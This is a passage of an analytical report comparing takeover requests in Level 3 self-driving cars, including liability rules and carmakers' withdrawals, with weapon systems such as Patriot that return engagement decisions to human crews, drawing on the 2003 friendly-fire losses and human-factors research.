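| Germany | Presumed at fault, but can rebut this; insurer pays the victim | Whether the delay was culpable |
| United Kingdom | Immune if the transition period is longer than eight seconds | Length of the period, and how the car handled the non-response |
| China, draft law | Probably not responsible | Whether the system still counts as active |
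| United States | Open to a negligence claim | State law and evidence of what a careful driver would do |

### A handback just before the crash

Critics of Level 3 worry that a carmaker could design its system to request a takeover a second or two before an unavoidable collision and then blame the driver. A car that detects an obstacle late will produce the same sequence even if it wasn't designed to, and its recorder will show a request and no response from the driver.

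German law protects the victim against this, because the keeper's insurer pays regardless of who was driving. It protects the driver less clearly. The system must give notice with "sufficient" time before it returns control, but the Act does not define what is sufficient. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill did not define a timely request. A driver who gets a second and a half can hardly be at fault for hesitating. The missing definition matters much more at eight seconds, when both sides have an arguable case.

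German law requires the car to keep a record that prevents a carmaker from claiming that the driver was steering all along. The record does not show whether the takeover request should have come earlier, because that depends on what the sensors detected and when.

The British Act addresses the objection more directly, because a late request cannot end the immunity before the transition period is over. If the driver has taken over by the moment of impact, the immunity still covers an offence that results from something the car did earlier, unless the driver's own conduct also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver. The government reads this as protecting people who get control back too late for careful driving to avoid the offence.

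Under this rule, a user-in-charge who does nothing for the whole transition period keeps full immunity, while one who takes the wheel after two seconds can be prosecuted for a careless swerve. On an open road, waiting does little harm, since the user can spend the extra seconds checking the mirrors. With an obstacle ahead, the law gives a cautious user a reason to leave the car to deal with it, which is sensible only if the car can stop.

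The Chinese draft, as Huang describes it, would remove most of the carmaker's incentive for a last-second handback if the maker stayed responsible until the driver had resumed control. That incentive would return if the maker's responsibility ended when the car issued the takeover request. In the United States, a 2021 NHTSA order made carmakers report crashes in which the automation had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A last-second handback would not keep such a crash out of the reports, though the order does not decide liability.

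### Level 3 cars on sale

Legal permission did not bring Level 3 cars to market quickly. In April 2021, nearly four years after Germany changed its law, the German government knew of no application to approve one. It suggested that one reason was that the first UN technical rules had only just come into force. Japan allowed Level 3 cars on its roads from April 2020 and approved a Honda with a traffic-jam system, which the company planned to launch in March 2021.

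Germany's vehicle authority has since approved two systems:

| System | Cars | Top speed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | S-Class, EQS | 60 km/h at first, 95 km/h since 2025 | No further installation in new cars for now |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 7 Series, i7 | 60 km/h | Dropped with the 7 Series facelift |

Both systems were options costing about €6,000. At 95 km/h, the Mercedes has to stay in the right-hand motorway lane behind another vehicle. According to S&P Global, the systems worked only in good weather and on approved German motorways. Mercedes-Benz also obtained permission to offer Drive Pilot in California and Nevada.

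In China, two Level 3 models received conditional market permits in 2025, according to 蔺. Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher at North China University of Technology, expects Level 3 cars to reach larger numbers there between the second half of 2026 and 2027. The permits alone do not show that many people will buy the cars.

### Why the carmakers withdrew

BMW has given the clearest account of its decision. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the company told the German motoring press that cost and customer demand did not match. The sensors and computers were expensive, and drivers could use the system only in limited conditions. In March 2026, BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, but that the company would return to it if a viable business model emerged.

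When Mercedes-Benz presented the new S-Class in January 2026, it announced that it would not install Level 3 in further new cars for the time being. Press reports gave a similar reason, that the system cost too much for the number of people who wanted it. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive system in 2025 without ever bringing it to market, and S&P Global lists high cost, complex validation and limited buyer interest as the reasons. The evidence for these two companies' reasons is weaker than for BMW's because it comes from journalists and analysts.

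Law contributed mainly by limiting the market. According to S&P Global, only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had written the UN rules for speeds up to 130 km/h into national law. German studies and industry bodies name the lack of harmonised international rules as the biggest obstacle, because a carmaker cannot recover its costs from sales in Germany alone. S&P Global also cites the carmaker's liability as one reason the operating conditions are narrow.

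None of the three companies is reported to have withdrawn because handbacks were unsafe, but handbacks may have made the product less attractive. A system that works only in slow traffic and good weather returns control often, for example when a jam clears while the driver is watching a film. S&P Global reports that regular deactivation disappointed customers.

BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the speed of the Level 3 system, and costs far less. Switching from Level 3 to Level 2 removes the problem of recalling a driver who was reading, but it brings back the problem Victor's team found on the test track, where some supervising drivers watched a hazard and still hit it. Mercedes-Benz also plans a Level 4 S-Class taxi for business customers in 2026, in which passengers would have no duty to take over.

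Germany's authority also approved two systems, and the withdrawals were commercial decisions. The Chinese permits therefore don't show that China solved a problem the German carmakers could not. The Chinese models have yet to face the same test of whether enough customers will pay.

### No public record of how owners respond

No figures appear to have been published on crashes in these cars while Level 3 was active, or on how often owners failed to respond to a takeover request. The number of equipped cars is also unknown, because the German authorities do not record which registered S-Class and 7 Series cars have the option, and the manufacturers have not said how many they sold with it.

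With so few cars, a crash count would be weak evidence of how safe the system is. If 500 cars each drove 5,000 kilometres a year with the system on, they would cover 2.5 million kilometres in total. At the Swedish motorway rate of one severe crash every 126 million kilometres, they would average one severe crash about every 50 years, so a system much more dangerous than an ordinary driver could easily go three or four years without one.

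Failures to respond would be far easier to measure. If each of the same 500 cars stopped automatically twice a year, as estimated earlier for a commuter, there would be about 1,000 cases annually. BMW and Mercedes-Benz could publish the counts from the cars' recorders without identifying any driver.

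## Weapon systems that return decisions to their operators

There is even less public evidence on how weapon operators respond to a handback than on how car owners do. The best documented cases concern Patriot, a US Army system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The public accounts of the investigations do not describe these losses as failed handbacks, although some writers treat them that way.

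### What happens if the crew does nothing

Weapon systems can share engagement authority with their crews in several ways, which are easiest to distinguish by what happens if the crew does nothing. A system that returns a decision to the crew holds its fire until someone approves. A system that gives the crew a veto fires unless someone objects in time. A system that takes the decision away fires before the crew can approve or object.

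*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air defence, reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and informs the operator afterwards, if at all.

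| Event | If the crew does nothing | Level | Nearest Patriot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System returns the decision | It holds fire | 5 | Semi-automatic mode |
| Crew has a veto | It fires | 6 | Automatic mode against ballistic missiles |
| System takes the decision | It fires before the crew has a say | 7 to 10 | The F/A-18 loss, in part |

The first example is imperfect because the operator of a Patriot in semi-automatic mode has engagement authority all along, so the system has nothing to give back. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the computer helps to find and classify a target in this mode, but the operator must authorise the shot. In a true handback, a system that had been firing by itself would stop and prompt the crew to decide. No public account of the 2003 losses describes such an event, and neither does Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has been involved with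 Patriot for more than 35 years.

The operator's veto is much better documented. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile after launch. Crews used this mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991 and 2003 because such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to handle every step.

An operator who switches Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic deliberately gives control to the computer, which is "trading" control in Sheridan's terms. The F/A-18 case is closer to the system taking the decision, because the officer in charge believed there was still a choice about whether to fire.

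### How Patriot came to fire by itself

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where it is much more likely to misclassify what it detects. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But Hawley writes that the Army did not fully grasp how much the two systems' surroundings differed, and that Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent. In the following years the Army relied more on the automatic mode while giving operators less training and staffing crews with less experienced people.

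The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how Patriot performed in the 2003 Iraq war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But the board also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war.

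Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or nearly one a minute, compared with one ballistic missile every 80 hours. When friendly aircraft so outnumber missiles, even a very rare mistake matters. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, although two losses in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. The 18% is a poor guide to future wars because a 95% confidence interval for two cases in 11 runs from about 2% to 52%.

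### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They launched an interceptor in self-defence.

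The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British summary does not name the engagement mode. Hawley writes that after this loss, Patriot units could "remain" in automatic mode with their launchers on standby, which implies that they had been using it before. But according to the British inquiry, the crew made the decision and launched the missile. The automatic setting may have covered only ballistic missiles, since Hawley calls the mode in the later incident "tactical ballistic missile automatic". In that case, the crew would have had to decide about an anti-radiation missile themselves.

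The battery's crew had little information beyond the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace picture and could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its own crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

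The inquiry also blamed the computer's classification rules. Programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them broad enough to match a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought the rules should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So the crew had time to avoid the mistake, but their training discouraged them from waiting. US Central Command found that they had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

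According to the British account, the crew had the authority to fire throughout and fired because the computer had made a wrong classification, so this was not a handback.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement. They had units leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could choose a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

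On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit near Karbala in central Iraq reported a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher engaged the target as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

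The public accounts differ on what the radars detected. Hawley says electromagnetic interference produced a false track and no missile existed. The interceptor's own radar seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that two batteries and the command post all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Their matching reports made everyone more confident, but if interference was the cause, the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because one source of interference can disturb several radars.

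The accounts also differ about the order. The Post says the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a news report on the same summary, quotes the summary as saying the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and violated the procedures for doing so. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television investigation based partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that an order to ready the launchers started an automated launch. This supports Hawley's version.

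No public source gives the exact time the operators had to decide. Riggs's sources said the supposed missile was only seconds from hitting the battery. The operators could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked. According to the pilot's father, they destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after the pilot saw the launch, so anyone who wanted to abort them had to recognise the mistake within that time.

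An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which may explain why the accounts never fully matched.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
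| Mode | Not stated in the British summary | Automatic, launchers on standby |
| Decision the crew faced | Whether to fire in self-defence | Whether to ready the launchers |
| What they knew | Missile symbol, no IFF reply, little else | Missile track that several units had reported |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Seconds, exact number not public |
| Shift of authority | None | From the crew to the system, unnoticed |

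The F/A-18 case was the opposite of a handback. The standby setting had given the crew a say over each shot, and the tactical director's order took it away.

### Failed handbacks or something else

Neither of the 2003 Patriot cases fits well with the explanation given by Freedburg (2017), a defence journalist, who argued that Patriot, Tesla cars and Airbus jets had killed people because humans could not switch quickly enough from monitoring a computer to directing it. The crew that fired on the Tornado did switch, and within a minute they had noticed the symbol, checked the IFF and fired. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case also acted, but misunderstood what the system would do next. Human factors researchers call this mode confusion, and a faster response would not have prevented it.

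Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts more weight on software procurement. He argues that in four cases, including the Patriot losses, the choices of senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the risk of accidents. He does not deny that people made errors. The Tornado inquiry somewhat supports his view, since the operators had not written the broad classification rules. Even with a perfect handback request, the system would still have given that crew the wrong symbol.

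Time did make a difference on the night the F/A-18 was lost. About 100 miles further south, another battery's radar showed the pilot's wingman as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say this crew had more time because it was further back, and that its officers examined the flight data despite an order to launch. They did not fire, and the wingman got home. This compares only two crews, and the second was probably under less pressure because the supposed missile was not heading for it.

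### Why Hawley thinks monitors make poor decision-makers

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how operators could be vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory then spent several months reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

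Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to the design. Engineers automated the functions they could and left the rest to the operators, paying little attention to what that work consisted of or whether people could do it. In practice, the operators mostly had to watch the system and catch its errors.

Hawley and colleagues give two reasons why this arrangement fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and after about half an hour even highly motivated operators find it hard to keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. The leftover tasks also don't form a coherent job, so operators cannot build a good mental model of how the system reaches its decisions and don't know when to doubt it. When something goes wrong, they have to recover their situation awareness before they can choose what to do.

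Training could make up for some of this, but Army training for Patriot focused on routine drills. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He also doubts that better training would be enough, and wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system.

By Hawley's own account, he set out the argument's main points in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. He also says, however, that his field can predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing. The half-hour limit comes from general vigilance research, which did not test Patriot crews.

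The British summary gives no sign that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was inattentive. The crew responded promptly but misjudged the computer's classification. This fits Hawley's points about trust and training better than his point about boredom.

Events the day after the F/A-18 loss also complicate the claim that monitors cannot decide at short notice. According to Riggs's sources, the radar of the battery involved showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the crew had lost contact with the command post. The crew had the authority to fire but did not, because their commanders no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The crew was monitoring the same equipment as before but now had a strong reason to doubt it. Crews may therefore be able to intervene if they know how the system fails, although this crew learned that from a fatal mistake.

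Hawley does not oppose automatic fire in general. He accepts that in a mass ballistic missile attack, operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn, through experience, when they can rely on the system and when they need to check it.

### What changed after 2003

The most drastic change came immediately after the F/A-18 loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request permission. Patriot units launched nothing more in that campaign, and the rule went untested because no further ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

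The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This moves Patriot from level 6 back to level 5 on Sheridan's scale. It would address the F/A-18 accident, since readying a launcher would no longer be enough to fire it. It would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the operators consented to that engagement.

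For that kind of error, crews need better information and better judgement. The Army added engagement oversight to the chain of command and included situations like those of 2003 in its training. Trainees now learn to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a target. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

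The training reforms were only partial. Hawley's team ran a trial course for participants from a working Patriot unit. Expert instructors used "deliberate practice", which is meant to build expertise instead of drilling procedures. Hawley reports positive results on every criterion but gives no figures. Units could then buy the trial's equipment, but the Army made little effort to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient, which takes several years. Hawley reported in 2017 that operational tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

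Friendly fire has continued in other air defence units. In 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. One missile hit a jet, and its crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and blamed rushed training and failed equipment, among other causes. Those causes can lead to such an accident even when no system hands a decision back to its operator.

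In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences fired on American F-15E aircraft. New Lines' *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* links the event to automation in its title, but reports that neither government had explained how it happened. Janes noted that neither had named the unit responsible. These early reports can't support any conclusion about automation.

### What experiments would have to measure

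The investigators of the 2003 losses were looking for causes and blame, and did not try to measure how long a crew needs to take back a decision. Their best figure, one minute in the Tornado case, is how long the crew had to decide. It does not show how long the crew took or how long a careful crew would have needed.

Little air defence research is designed to answer such questions. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues write that supervisory control, in which people monitor an automated system and step in when necessary, "remains largely unaddressed" in this field, and that most of the relevant research concerns equipment design. Any handback would start with the operator in this supervisory role.

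Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment on dividing work between people and computers, in which Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that performance was better when the division could change during the task than when it was fixed. Hawley and colleagues don't give the number of participants or the size of the effect. In the scheme they describe, the operator decides when to change the division, so the result provides little evidence about how people perform when a system interrupts them.

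In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues examine how automation could let one person control several drones. They describe a "critical need" for research on how people work with mixed groups of drones. Experiments on this would be relevant to handbacks if the automation gave up a task without warning and the experimenters recorded how quickly and how well the operator resumed it.

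An experimenter could let a simulated air defence system engage targets by itself for several hours, then have it stop at an ambiguous track and leave the decision to fire to the crew. The experimenter would record when the crew first looked at the track, what they checked, when they decided and whether they were right. The ambiguous tracks would have to include both friendly aircraft and enemy missiles, because if all of them were friendly, a crew that never fired would get a perfect score.

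Such an experiment is hard to make realistic. At the 2003 rate, a participant would wait 80 hours for each real missile. If the experimenter shows one every ten minutes, participants will be more alert than a crew in the field and have better reason to expect that a track is hostile.

Such an experiment would also need many crews. Suppose that crews given little time wrongly fire at a friendly aircraft in 20% of cases, and that a longer warning cuts this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the experimenter would need about 200 crews in each group, or 400 in total, if every crew decided once. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units in 2003, which would supply 120 crews at three per unit. The experimenter would therefore have to test each crew several times, and the crews would know what to expect after the first surprise.

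Patriot's built-in training mode and the Army's operational tests, which still produce errors like those of 2003, may already offer a cheaper source of data. If testers recorded when each track appeared, when the crew checked its speed and when the crew decided, they could measure how long trained operators take to reject a false classification. To measure a true handback, they would also have to program the system to stop and return the decision.

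## Testing which driving results hold for weapons

Until somebody measures how long weapon crews need to take back a decision, anyone who has to judge a weapon handback must borrow from driving research, and some of its results mislead. Five questions help to sort them:

1. What kind of task does the system return?
2. How many seconds does the crew have, and how many does it need?
3. What was the crew following before the handback?
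4. What does the system do if nobody answers?
5. Who is responsible in the meantime?

A hypothetical air defence battery fires by itself within limits its commanders have chosen. When it cannot classify a track, it stops, sounds an alarm and returns engagement authority to its crew. This is a true handback, unlike the 2003 Patriot cases.

### What kind of task comes back

A driver who takes over resumes a continuous task and can correct a poor first input a moment later, for example by easing off the brake. A weapon crew has to make a single judgement about whether a track is hostile, and the input that follows may launch a missile. The operator can perhaps abort the missile, but has little time. An interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s takes four seconds to reach an aircraft 5 kilometres away and approaching at 250 m/s.

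Findings about how fast drivers get their hands and feet ready have little bearing on weapon control, because the operator already sits at the console. Findings about how well drivers understand the situation are more relevant. In Victor's test-track experiment, five drivers hit a garbage bag even though they were watching the road, and an operator can likewise look at a symbol without understanding what it means. Endsley and Kiris's finding that people with poor situation awareness decide more slowly after a failure is more relevant still, because it concerns decisions instead of steering.

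In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) gives a psychological reason for treating driving and weapon control differently. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants limits on robotic weapons, distinguishes the fast, automatic reasoning people use for cycling or tennis from slow deliberation, which stress and haste easily disrupt. Automatic reasoning settles on one interpretation and does not look for missing evidence. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone looks around and sees a wolf hunting the man's goats.

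Steering relies heavily on automatic reasoning, so a driver can do part of it well within seconds. Sharkey argues that a judgement about a target needs deliberation. But experience makes some judgements both fast and reliable, and a seasoned operator may recognise an airliner at a glance. Much depends on what the operator has practised. Hawley's complaint about rote drills in Patriot training is relevant because drills in which the system is always right teach operators to agree with it quickly.

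### How many seconds there are and how many the crew needs

Suppose the battery returns the decision to its crew when an aircraft flying towards it at 250 m/s is 15 kilometres away, and the crew must launch by the time the aircraft is 5 kilometres away to protect the site. The crew then has 10,000/250 = 40 seconds. If a missile covers the same distance at 900 m/s, the crew has about 11 seconds.

A designer who relied on driving research might add a three-second takeover time to a six-second takeover buffer, the longest Liang and colleagues recommend, and require nine seconds. Both handbacks would then meet that requirement, the missile's with two seconds to spare.

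A takeover time of two to three seconds does not show how long a crew needs to judge a target, because the measurement stops at the first deliberate input. Drivers work out much of the situation after that point. Most of the tired drivers in Braunschweig were physically ready well before many of them had checked the mirror. A driver can brake first and assess the rest of the traffic while the car slows, but a crew has to classify the target before it launches. A crew that approved every track within 2.5 seconds would have a short takeover time but would be useless as a check.

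The time people need to build up situation awareness is a better starting point. In Tan and Zhang's web experiment, awareness levelled off with warnings of 16 to 30 seconds. That figure comes from people judging motorway traffic, whereas a crew has to check a track's speed, height and course and query its IFF equipment, so it is only a rough guide. The times below are invented, with the nearest driving evidence beside them:

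| Stage | Time | Nearest driving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and find the track | 3 s | Mean takeover times of 2 to 3 s |
| Understand what the track is | 18 s | Awareness levels off at 16 to 30 s |
| Decide and enter the decision | 9 s | None |
| Total | 30 s | |

On these figures, the crew decides about the aircraft with ten seconds to spare, but the missile passes the last useful launch point 19 seconds before the crew decides.

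The average again doesn't show how many crews are too slow. If crews' times follow a log-normal curve with a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 12, about one crew in six is still undecided when the aircraft reaches 5 kilometres. Fewer than one crew in a hundred decides in time about the missile. To give 95% of crews long enough, the battery would have to allow 52 seconds, which means returning the decision to them when the aircraft is 18 kilometres away or the missile is 52 kilometres away. The driving result about sensor range holds here without adjustment, since the distance covered while the crew decides grows in direct proportion to the approach speed.

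The missile case is probably worse than this, because the calculation uses the same last launch point, 5 kilometres, for both targets. At that distance, the aircraft is 20 seconds from the site and the missile less than six. If the battery needs 20 seconds between launch and the target's arrival in both cases, it must launch by the time the missile is 18 kilometres away, so a handback at 15 kilometres is too late.

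### What the crew was following beforehand

Findings about monotony matter more for weapons than findings about phones and films, because an operator on duty is supposed to be watching the screen. The Braunschweig drivers tired quickly when they had nothing to do, and Hawley's half-hour limit on vigilance suggests much the same for operators. The comparison is imperfect, because those drivers had no duty to monitor anything, while an operator has colleagues and a supervisor who can help them stay alert.

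Professional crews can still lose track of what their system is doing. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* (2017) recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. When the airspeed indicators froze, the autopilot lost its data and disengaged, leaving the pilots in full control. One of them kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and 228 people died. The aircraft would have overridden that input in its normal mode, but it was in an emergency mode that the pilots had met only in simulations. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening.

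This was a true handback to a trained team, which makes it a closer parallel to the battery than any motorway takeover. But it is a single accident that people study because it ended badly, so it can't show how often trained crews cope.

A crew that has already looked at a track needs less time when the alarm sounds. If updating its picture takes three seconds instead of 18, the total falls to 15 seconds. The crew then has 25 seconds to spare against the aircraft and is only four seconds too slow for the missile. The battery could warn the crew early about doubtful tracks at long range, as a car can warn its driver before a motorway exit. As in driving, earlier warnings would mean more false alarms.

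Driving research does not cover the effects of an opponent. Nobody on a motorway gains by making a car issue a takeover request at the worst moment, but an enemy can jam a radar, send decoys or fly an ambiguous path. Suppose two doubtful aircraft cross the 15-kilometre line ten seconds apart, and each decision takes the crew 30 seconds. The crew decides on the first aircraft in time but on the second ten seconds too late. Two cheap decoys could therefore occupy the crew while the real attack arrives. A handback that works in peacetime trials may fail for this reason alone, so testers should measure how well it works with several tracks at once.

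Teams help with this load because one person can query a track while another watches the rest of the sky. Teams can also reinforce a mistake, as happened with the matching missile reports before the F/A-18 loss.

### What happens if nobody answers

When a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which usually lowers the danger to everyone. A weapon has no equivalent, because holding fire protects friendly aircraft and airliners but may expose the people the battery is defending, while firing does the reverse.

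A simple count of lives shows how far the better default depends on the circumstances. Let *D* be the number of people at the defended site and *N* the number aboard the aircraft if it is harmless. Assume that a hostile aircraft would kill everyone at the site and that the interceptor never misses. Firing then costs fewer lives on average if the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds

*N* / (*N* + *D*)

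With 50 people at the site, the threshold is 4% if the aircraft might be a friendly jet with a crew of two, and 85% if it might be an airliner with 290 people aboard. The same battery would therefore need opposite defaults on different days. The calculation also leaves out the law. Sharkey points out that a weapon that attacks unless somebody objects undermines presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians.

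Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose handling this variation with "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine how much human control the law requires for each use. Such a rule could require the battery to hold fire wherever airliners fly and allow a less restrictive default over a closed stretch of sea. Commanders would have to decide which default applies before the alarm sounds, which is an advantage over a single default. But an enemy who learns the rule can exploit it, for example by approaching along an airline route.

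The law does not require that a person be able to stop every weapon at every moment. McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that states often tolerate some inability to intervene, as with missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines left unsupervised for long periods. The missile example offers only limited justification for the battery, because whoever fires an unguided missile has normally chosen the target.

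### Who is responsible in the meantime

Britain's rules for self-driving cars give users a transition period during which they are not responsible for how the car drives. A similar rule for weapons could state who holds engagement authority, and who would answer for a mistake, at each second after the alarm. With such a rule, the battalion's tactical director in the F/A-18 case might have known in advance whether he was expected to abort a missile within seconds of launch.

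The British rule works partly because the car goes on driving safely during the transition and an insurer pays the victims. The battery offers neither protection. Military responsibility also has a different purpose, which is to make people hesitate before they fire, and immunity during the transition would weaken that. Weapon control can therefore adopt the practice of fixing roles in advance, but not the immunity.

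Vague language makes the roles harder to assign. Hawley writes that Patriot has operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody has clearly defined, and that in practice a person sitting at the console can be enough to meet it. Smith (2017) observes that "control" suggests a feedback loop to an engineer and a grant of authority to a lawyer. For this reason, SAE avoided the word when it defined the levels of driving automation and instead assigned roles to the driver and the system. A weapon's operating rules could likewise assign roles to the operator and the weapon.

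The people responsible for a failure may also be far from the console. Ding traces one Patriot computer malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, which better organisation within the Army could not have prevented. A rule that covers only what the crew does after the alarm would leave these people out.

### Whether a late handback gives only nominal control

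Sharkey ranks human control of weapons in five levels. At the highest, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the next three, a person chooses from a list of targets, approves a target the program has selected, or has a limited time to veto an attack. At the lowest, the program attacks without human involvement. Sharkey accepts the highest level and, if there is time to deliberate, choosing from a list. He rejects the other three, which would rule out the invented battery if it selected a target and asked for approval, even if a person had 40 seconds to decide.

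His main evidence against mere approval is an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The experiment shows that people accept bad recommendations, but it doesn't show that a crew given no recommendation would make similar errors. The invented battery returns a decision to its crew because it cannot classify the track. If it displays the speed, height and IFF reply without a label such as "probably hostile", the crew has little to accept uncritically.

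Sharkey's objection to short deadlines is stronger. He lists the conditions an operator needs, including full awareness of the target area, active involvement, time to deliberate and a means of stopping the attack quickly. A crew that has only just looked up meets none of them in eleven seconds. But the Patriot losses, which he dates to 2004 and cites as errors caused by a fast veto, support him less than he suggests, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and chose to launch.

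Direct human control does not remove the danger of haste either. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses the American F-15 pilots who shot down two US helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 during Operation Provide Comfort. No automated system had handed the decision back to them. The article reports research in which people in combat under time pressure failed to weigh all the relevant information, and it suggests that autonomous weapons could in theory help. Any comparison of handbacks with direct human control has to count these human mistakes too.

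Hawley reaches a conclusion similar to Sharkey's from experience with crews, and he extends it to cars. In 2017 he wrote that past automation gave no support to the notion that drivers would "rapidly and seamlessly" take control in unusual situations. The driving experiments support his doubt about seamless takeovers but not about rapid ones. Drivers do respond rapidly, but Gold's drivers braked and swerved harshly.

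*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, goes further and calls it a design failure to give a person no function except approving a machine's actions. It argues that operators' attention wanes in such a job and that their skills fade until they cannot supervise. The driving evidence supports the claim about attention but does not settle whether skills fade.

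### Whether training and design can make it work

The best natural comparison is between Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, and Aegis, the US Navy's system for warships. Kahn and colleagues find that the two have very similar automatic functions but that the services use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy manual from 1991 warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

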